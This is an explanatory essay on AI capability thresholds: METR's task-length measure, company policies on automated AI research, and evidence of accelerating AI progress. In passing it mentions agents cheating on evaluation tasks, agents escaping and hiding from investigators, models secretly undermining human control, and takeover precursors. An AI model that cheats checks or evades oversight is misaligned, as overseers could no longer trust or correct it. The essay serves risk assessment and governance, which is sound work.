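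The "patient" expect the change to take several decades. They point to gaps in AI's capabilities and reliability, and to how slowly firms reorganize. Some of their evidence quickly became outdated. In April 2026 Tawil cited the score of about 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index as an important example of AI's limits, and seven months later the best score was ten times higher. The evidence that firms reorganize slowly has held up better.

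The "excited" expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys. They think workers will shift to tasks that AI can't do, consumers will spend the money they save on other things, and new businesses will hire people. One study found that Finnish firms adopting industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23 percent, because they used the machines to make new products. But the machines could not also design or sell those products.

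In terms of Korinek and Suh's model, the alarmed think machines will soon master nearly all cognitive tasks, the patient think the limit on what machines can do will rise slowly, and the excited think there will always be plenty of tasks beyond that limit. Benchmarks can help determine how fast the limit is rising, but they can't show whether the supply of harder tasks is endless, because they test only work that people already do.

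### Is a capability threshold the right instrument?

A test of a single specialist skill would miss this harm. A translation program may put translators out of work, but they can look for other jobs. The harm begins when AI can also do the jobs they would move to, which requires competence across many kinds of work. In this respect, a threshold based on general competence fits the danger better than one based on hacking, disposition or self-sustenance.

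Even if a government capped the generality of each AI system, a large enough collection of narrow systems might still replace its people, although building and maintaining them all would presumably be slower and more expensive. Korinek and Suh's economic model includes only the share of tasks that machines can do, so its results are the same whether one general system does them or ten thousand narrow ones.

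The right threshold is also unclear. In the table, when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, wages have almost finished collapsing in an economy with 10 machines per worker but are near their peak in one with 100. Stopping AI at that point would be too late for workers in the poorer economy but would keep wages near their peak in the richer one. The same test result would therefore call for different decisions in different countries, or in the same country ten years apart.

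Stopping AI would be expensive too. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, and that the cost would be low at first, but the country would eventually give up nearly all the output it could have had. Governments might do better to let automation proceed and change who benefits. If every citizen owned a share of the machines, the loss of wages would matter much less, and a threshold that blocked those machines would block them needlessly. But ownership may not secure influence forever. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which started with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

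Since the harm depends heavily on adoption, law and ownership, a government could tie its rules to AI's effects on society instead of to what a model can do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A government could add the share of its own revenue that comes from taxing wages. These measures depend on how AI is used, so they would reflect the combined effect of many mediocre models but not the existence of a brilliant one that nobody used. Their weakness is that they may prompt action too late, because by the time the government's revenue no longer depends on wages, workers may have lost much of the leverage they would need to demand a response.

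Capability scores are more useful as an early warning than as grounds for banning a model, so a sharp rise on the Remote Labor Index is a good reason to prepare. Tawil recommends collecting better data on how firms use AI, and testing retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. These measures protect incomes more than influence. To protect influence, legislatures could require that people hold certain positions, such as judge, lawmaker and military officer. There are too few of these jobs to support wages across the economy, but the people who hold them can refuse an order or overturn a decision. Korinek and Suh warn that these requirements may not last, because keeping a human judge would be hard to defend if an AI judge were demonstrably fairer.

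## One score for every autonomy risk: METR's task-length measure

In March 2024 METR, the nonprofit that studies whether agents could sustain themselves, proposed a single score for the dangers of AI systems acting alone, even though escape, self-support and the loss of human jobs each seem to need their own test. The score is a task length in hours. A developer would use it to decide which safeguards a model needs before anyone stores its weights, uses it, releases it or trains a more powerful version.

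METR called this an example protocol and expected others to improve it. The protocol covers any system that can carry out a substantial harmful task from start to finish without depending on people at each step, even if it hires or manipulates some of them. The system doesn't have to escape or have harmful goals of its own to count, since a thief could steal its weights and tell it what to do.

### How the 2024 score works

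METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Tasks at each level are about four times as long as those at the level below, from 1–4 minutes at level 0 to 64–256 hours at level 6. An evaluator works out the agent's average success rate at each level and adds the seven rates together to get *L*. The score, which METR called the horizon, is then:

*H* = 4^*L* / 60 hours

If an agent completes every task at levels 0, 1 and 2 and none above, *L* is 3 and *H* is 4³ = 64 minutes, which is where level 3 begins. For an agent without such a sharp limit, *H* is the length at which its failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones.

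METR illustrated the score with sample agents, two of which appear below as "steady" and "erratic". The "short-task" agent is invented and added here for comparison.

| Time a person needs | Example of a task | Steady | Erratic | Short-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | Answer a very quick research question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 94% | 70% | 100% |
| 15–60 minutes | Repair a Linux server | 80% | 60% | 100% |
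| 1–4 hours | Make a convincing phishing site | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 64–256 hours | Turn a network into a botnet | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| ***L*** | | 3.34 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| ***H*** | | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

The steady agent's rates add up to 3.34, and 4^3.34 is about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. The erratic agent's rates add up to 3.7, which gives 169 minutes, or 2.8 hours. The erratic agent fails 30 percent of the tasks that take a person about ten minutes but completes 20 percent of those that take a month. The short-task agent has the same score as the erratic agent but never completes a task that takes a person more than four hours.

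Which of these agents is most dangerous depends on the harm, so no single number could rank them correctly in every case. If the harm requires one month-long job, such as building a botnet, the erratic agent has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and the other two have no chance. If it requires twenty ten-minute jobs in a row without a mistake, the short-task agent always succeeds, the steady agent succeeds 29 percent of the time, and the erratic agent succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time.

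METR knew about this problem and advised evaluators who see a profile like the erratic agent's to assume that the score is misleading. It also noted that the top two levels contained only one or two tasks. If a level has only one task, an agent that has memorized the solution gains a full point of *L*, which quadruples its score.

The formula also gives the same credit for raising the success rate from 0 to 10 percent on month-long tasks as for raising it from 90 to 100 percent on the easiest ones. METR agreed that the first improvement should ideally count for more, but replied that most of its tasks were routine ones an agent would need to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that succeeds at each step 10 percent of the time has one chance in a trillion of getting through twelve steps in a row. This is a good reason to discount occasional successes when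 the danger is an agent supporting itself for months, but not when one success is enough to do the damage, as it might be with the botnet in METR's own list.

### The one-hour bound

METR said it could not yet defend a full set of rules matching scores to safeguards, but it offered one bound it called very conservative. METR thought that storing, using or releasing a model that scores below one hour, or training a successor with up to four times its effective computing power, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophic harm.

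METR's 0.1 percent figure came from an illustration. A developer that accepts a risk of less than 1 percent over its whole existence may have to keep the risk from its next few scale-ups below 0.1 percent, because ten steps at that level would bring the total to almost 1 percent. METR added that most industries tolerate much less risk, and that the global community should decide how much to accept.

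METR did not claim that a model scoring above one hour is dangerous. It expected that the right response to a worrying score would often be to pause and build better tests, because expensive safeguards might address a risk that didn't exist. It considered a month and $2 million a reasonable limit for each evaluation.

### Dangers that a low score does not rule out

METR listed several serious dangers that its protocol would not catch. A model might be so good at one narrow field of science that people could use it to invent new weapons. Its advice might greatly increase the number of people able to create a pandemic. It might make convincing fakes so easy to produce that the public can no longer tell what is true. It might also reinforce stereotypes and existing moral mistakes. METR also mentioned a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using computers, and one that knows nothing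 about software but excels at everything else.

The first two items on the list don't require the AI to have agency. A program that designs molecules has no goals and takes no actions. But a group of people might already have the goal, the money and the patience to work in secret for years, and lack only one piece of knowledge. If the program supplies that knowledge, the group has everything its plan requires, even though the program would fail almost every task in the table. People can already plan over the long term and recover from errors.

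Proponents of the general-competence argument can answer that such people are rare. Few want to kill on a large scale, and fewer can keep a team together for years without someone talking to the police. An autonomous agent would remove the need for a team, and a developer can run thousands of copies. This explains well why autonomy adds to the danger, but it doesn't show that a model with a low score is safe, because even one capable group might be enough.

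General competence can still be one hazard among several, but this counts against using a general score in place of narrow tests. The argument for a general threshold was that every narrow test misses some route to harm, but a general test also misses some. METR recommended separate evaluations for the other dangers. It tackled autonomy first because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be quite general, at least across language-based work on a computer.

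### The 2025 time horizon

A year later METR replaced the sum of success rates with a fitted curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, now the usual measure of agents. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the agent several times on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

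ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes for 50 percent success and about 30 minutes for 80 percent. These two figures imply that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the agent's odds of success by about 0.57. According to the curve, the agent would still have a 6 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person two working weeks.

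The old and new scores are both in hours, but they aren't interchangeable, because the old one is a total over seven levels and the new one is a point on a curve. METR also changed the tasks. The two scores can still be close. When fitted to the success rates in the table, with each level at its typical length, the curve gives about 1.7 hours for the steady agent and 3.1 for the erratic one. But METR attached its 0.1 percent bound to the old score, so readers can't simply read that bound off the new chart.

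A 50 percent horizon also doesn't mean the agent has an even chance on each task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this pattern more generally. Repeated runs of the same AI on the same task all ended the same way 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Extra attempts therefore help an agent less than its average success rate suggests. A safety calculation that treats attempts as independent, as the botnet example above did, will overstate the danger from retries and understate how reliable the agent is at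 the tasks it has mastered.

### From one hour to a working week

The measured horizons have grown quickly, and so has the uncertainty about them.

| Model | Reported | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |
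| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | – |

METR based its judgment that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk on a projection of the trend. In its worst case, the horizon would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay under 20 hours, a level it still considered low risk. An agent at that level would probably fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

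METR also checked whether details of the measurement could change its conclusion. The horizon rose to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR's count of successes included runs in which the agent had cheated, and to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks. Both figures are well inside the confidence interval.

Forecasts made at about the same time soon became outdated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that number literally, because the benchmark had few very long tasks and the model could do most of the benchmark's tasks. But with ten months of the year left, the forecast already looked much too low. Cotra also predicted that METR might struggle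 to create software tasks hard enough to measure the agents of late 2026.

To keep up with newer models, METR (2026) had already enlarged its collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But in May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's judgment of low risk had rested on models staying below 20 hours, so a developer whose model scored 17 could not have used the test to show that it was still under that limit.

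On November 20, 2026, METR published an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

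A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month pace METR first reported. METR originally projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours by mid-2027.

Agents did much worse at tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. This isn't surprising, because developers can apply reinforcement learning most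 easily to such tasks.

These results make it harder to treat the horizon as a measure of general competence. An agent can do a week's programming and still be unable to tell a useful test from a useless one. Whether poor judgment also makes an agent safer depends on the danger. It would hold back a long campaign for power more than a short escape. An agent gets quick, clear feedback when it rents a server or breaks into a network, but very little when it has to decide over several years whom to trust and when to act.

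### How much the number can bear

METR's chart measures success at tasks that mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained and have precise instructions, and a program can check most of the results. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

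Horizons can be far shorter outside software. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, one of its main authors reported that horizons for work that requires looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models saw poorly (METR 2026). For an agent with a two-hour horizon on software, that would mean between one and three minutes. If an escaping agent had to open a bank account through a website designed for people, its horizon for screen-based work would matter more than its software horizon. Better vision could remove this obstacle without changing the software horizon.

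Agents also do worse when the work is messy, with unclear goals or incomplete information. The 2025 paper reported this, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that it should have been the main result. No model in the paper succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Newer models have surely improved, but the headline chart was based mostly on tidy tasks, and success at those did not prevent the vending-machine failures.

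Reliability is another weak point. A system that hides from investigators may need to succeed 99 times in 100, and METR says that measuring this would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, more than its whole collection contained. Even the 80 percent horizon may be too long. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calculates that METR overstates it roughly tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. If so, the 80 percent horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be closer to three minutes than 30.

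Two reanalyses in the autumn of 2026 tested METR's statistics. METR had assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found a nearly straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

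METR had wanted an evenly spaced scale so that developers could see how much safety margin they had left. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, fifteen times shorter than the 2024 bound of one hour. But if tasks across most of that range were about equally hard, a modest improvement could have used up nearly all of the margin. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

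The human times are uncertain too. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how such uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the attempts at which people had failed, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's timings were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

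So the rate of growth is the most reliable thing on the chart, and the height of any one point is among the least reliable. Forecasters mainly need the rate, but a regulator setting a threshold needs the height. Measurements could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured anywhere from 26 minutes to 2 hours 18 minutes could be on either side of a one-hour line. At a doubling time of four months, a developer takes about ten months to cross that range. The regulator could set the line lower to be safe, but would then stop even more models that are harmless.

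### Passing the bound without a catastrophe

GPT-5 was well past one hour by August 2025, at least on the newer measure, and many stronger models have followed. None has caused a catastrophe, but that doesn't by itself show that METR raised a false alarm.

But METR said only that models below the line were probably safe, and did not warn about models above it. The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about whether one hour was the right place for the line. Suppose each new model above one hour carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, ten times what METR's example would allow. There would still be an 82 percent chance that twenty such models caused no catastrophe. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk per model was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 models without a catastrophe.

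The agents' actual abilities are better evidence. The models that first passed one hour could not keep a small shop profitable, let alone pay for their own servers while hiding from the police. One hour would have been far too low a threshold for requiring developers to stop, because nearly every useful agent of 2026 would have been a false alarm, but it was defensible as a threshold for pausing for a month to test more carefully. A developer that ran ten evaluations a year at METR's suggested limit would have spent $20 million, which is small compared with the cost of training the models.

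The bound is best understood as a deliberately early warning, and its main fault is that no further threshold followed it. METR warned in 2024 that rewriting a test after a model crossed a threshold could undermine the public accountability thresholds are meant to create, because developers would have the motive and opportunity to shape the new test. Twenty months later, METR was treating a task length of 20 hours as low risk. It had good reasons, since by then it had seen how agents behaved outside the laboratory. But the length it considered low risk had risen about as fast as the models' abilities, so someone who distrusted the industry could fairly ask what length would be too high.

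GPT-6 Astra has now also passed 20 hours. This gives more reason for concern about AI research, because much of that work is the kind of programming at which the measured horizons are longest. It doesn't show that such agents can support themselves, given the losses in December's business trials. It also doesn't contradict METR's six-month forecast, which had already expired.

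## A narrower threshold: automating AI research

AI research automation means AI systems building better AI systems. Much of that work is programming whose results a computer can check, the kind of task at which agents have improved fastest. A threshold on this one activity is the strongest alternative to a threshold on general competence. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading AI companies largely replaced their original, broader autonomy thresholds with this one.

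### Two precursors to a takeover

In its 2025 reports on OpenAI's models, METR named two abilities as precursors to a significant risk of AI takeover. One is self-sustaining operation outside human control. The other is making AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI help, or otherwise causing a rapid jump in capabilities. If AI systems have neither ability, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low, although it says there may be other paths to it.

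This challenges the claim that narrow tests will always miss some route to harm, because it implies that two such tests cover most routes to a takeover. If a model lacks both abilities, that is a reason to think the risk is low, but having one of them doesn't show that the risk is high.

A tenfold speed-up would require agents to do nearly all the engineering, because people would have little time to check it. If a researcher spends 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of an agent's programming, the work can go at most four times as fast. METR thought that reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. It concluded in November 2025 that agents built over the next six months were unlikely to produce a tenfold speed-up.

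### Why AI research might be the bottleneck

An agent that can't support itself or break into a bank today might have a successor that can. If AI could build that successor quickly, every narrow test would soon be out of date. A dangerous skill that is four years away at the usual pace would arrive in two years if progress were twice as fast, and in less than five months if it were ten times as fast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict changes of this size, with many years of progress compressed into months.

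*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) describes two ways this could happen, both of which it calls speculative. AI systems might improve their own algorithms and so become better at improving algorithms, or they might generate training data, learn from it, and then generate better data. Either loop could leave governments and safety researchers too little time to respond to new dangers. It would also make theft more serious, because a stolen model could go on improving without a team of expert researchers.

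But AI research automation isn't strictly a bottleneck, because dangerous systems could arrive without it. Human researchers have been giving AI systems new skills for decades. If they take four years to build an agent that can escape and support itself, that agent is as dangerous as one an automated laboratory builds in five months. Automation mostly affects how soon the danger arrives and how much warning people get.

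The warning is valuable because Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. But a regulator who watched only for automated research could miss a danger that ordinary research produced slowly.

The feedback may also be weaker than the argument assumes. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and each discovery tends to make the next one harder. If these limits take effect early, making researchers much faster would speed up AI progress only modestly, and a strict threshold on automating AI research would stop useful work for little benefit.

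### How company policies changed

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked safeguards to capability thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed at the time to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. One threshold concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", an ability much like self-sustaining operation.

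Thirteen months later Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that called for more testing and faster preparation but no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. The changelog reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the original threshold as a stopgap while the company worked out what the threats were. Anthropic had decided that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not justify stricter safeguards.

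The same update added a threshold on AI research. Anthropic added it because rapid and unpredictable advances might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and because automated AI research might give early warning of automated research in other fields. In March 2025 it split the threshold into a lower level, the ability to automate entry-level AI research, and a higher level, the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it had become harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the lower level, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

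The version that took effect in July 2026 covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. These include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess. A model can cross the threshold in either of two ways:

- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
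- **Acceleration:** AI progress reaches "double the rate of progress" that Anthropic would expect, and double the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic revised the wording twice within five months of introducing it. In April it clarified that "double" referred to the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress stayed constant only because AI's help offset a slowdown elsewhere. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

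OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed in a similar way. The first version, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to survive without human help and to improve AI. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this category with AI self-improvement. It moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of topics for further research because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The highest level now required fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

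In February 2025 Google DeepMind dropped its 2024 threshold on acquiring resources, kept the one on AI research, and added thresholds for models that might secretly undermine human control. Clymer and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's concern that accelerated research could result in "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

These changes were reasonable, since the early autonomy thresholds described agents that turned out to be fairly harmless. They were also convenient for these companies, because a strict limit on autonomy would restrict the products they sell, while a limit on AI research mostly affects work inside their own laboratories.

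The consequences of crossing the threshold also became milder, at least at Anthropic. It now plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for problems, run ambitious security projects and publish reports with outside review. But it commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have stronger safeguards. It says that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace of development.

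### Two other lists of thresholds

In December 2024, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that should trigger costly safeguards and, if necessary, delay. The essay appeared at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The tripwires are AI that can:

- guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction;
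- help a moderately resourced state program deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective;
- greatly strengthen such a state program's cyber operations;
- greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities;
- automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after society responds. Fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defenses after the first incidents. Each tripwire also has to suggest a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could run in practice. For weapons, an AI model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon.

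None of Karnofsky's tripwires covers an agent that supports itself. The only one that concerns autonomy is AI research, which he uses partly as a proxy for AI that could do research on its own in many other fields. This tripwire also partly answers the objection that no list of tests is complete, because it would give warning of dangers that aren't on the list, provided that they arrive through automated research. The other five cover dangers that people have already identified.

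Karnofsky later changed his mind about how binding such lists should be. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky supported Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy and came to see the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake.

Clymer and colleagues drew their two thresholds from a workshop of 20 experts from several countries. A developer crosses Threshold One when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then it should understand every safety-critical detail of how it trains and tests its models. It should also be able to detect agents that misuse its computers, for example by starting an unauthorized training run.

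Threshold Two is closer to the feared feedback loop. AI agents cross it if they can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this within, for example, a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and the help of only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Before agents cross the threshold, developers should be able to prevent the theft of their critical software and should rapidly tell their governments about new dangers.

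Because of the limits on computing power and staff, Threshold Two describes the danger from theft better than a measure of one company's pace does. A laboratory that doubles its progress with hundreds of experts and several data centers might not do so without them, and a thief might manage even less. But Threshold Two is hard to test before it is too late, and its proponents present both thresholds as aids to communication, not as triggers for action.

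### One scale for five thresholds

Tenfold, double and a fifth of the time sound like very different standards, but a simple model makes them easier to compare. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this model to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers.

Overall AI progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by combining their own labor with computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, and the computing power available for experiments doesn't change, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Anthropic's policy gives an example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so that each contributes half of overall progress. If AI makes researchers *L* times as fast, then:

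pace of algorithmic progress = √*L*

pace of overall progress = (1 + √*L*) / 2

| Threshold | Researchers | Algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One | **2×** | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 example | 9× | **3×** | 2× |
| Anthropic, 2026 (acceleration) | 9× | 3× | **2×** |
| METR, 2025 precursor | **10×** | 3.2× | 2.1× |
| OpenAI, 2025 (highest level) | 81× | 9× | **5×** |

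The bold figures come from the thresholds, and the rest are calculated from the formulas. The figures for Threshold One rest on the assumption that laying off half the staff halves the work done by staff.

On this model, METR's tenfold speed-up of researchers and Anthropic's doubling of AI progress are almost the same threshold. Clymer and colleagues' Threshold One comes much earlier, when the effect on overall progress would be hard to see in benchmark scores, and OpenAI's highest level comes much later.

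The results depend heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If labor had half as much weight as experiments, researchers would have to work 27 times as fast, instead of nine, to double overall progress. The formulas also leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so researchers would have to keep getting faster just to sustain a faster pace of progress.

### Early evidence of a speed-up

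Until the autumn of 2026, there was little sign that any company was near these thresholds. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with experienced open-source developers and found little or no benefit from AI tools, even on short tasks.

A later version of the experiment became unreliable, partly because the tools had become popular. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained had probably benefited less from AI than those who refused, so the experiment would understate the speed-up. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was probably helping more than it had a year earlier, but could not say how much more.

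Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's impressions. In May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Respondents thought it had tripled their speed. METR expected speed to overstate value, since people can quickly do work that they would otherwise not have bothered with. It also had some doubts about the size of both figures.

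Code output has grown much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code as in earlier years. Coding is only part of research, but METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that an eightfold increase implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

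Skeptics had good reasons that spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered what that claim would mean. On one interpretation, AI would help Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. The post called this very unlikely. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up AI progress much. The table supports that reasoning, since doubling researchers' speed raises overall progress by only about 20 percent.

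### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published much stronger evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

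The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true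 figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. If that guess is right, Anthropic would still have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before if AI had not contributed. The measurement covers well-specified tasks, so real-world ability may have grown more slowly.

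Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

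Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that outsiders could have missed the acceleration because publicly released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Only Anthropic's unreleased models showed that progress had stayed fast. One researcher who follows the subject closely had expected AI progress to speed up by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026.

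### How fast the researchers must be working

If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, the formulas imply that researchers are working about eight times as fast. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of four to 21 times, and the estimate that includes all developers corresponds to about three times. Crediting AI with only 80 percent of the acceleration lowers the main figure from eight to about six. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, with great uncertainty, because easy discoveries have been running out faster. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

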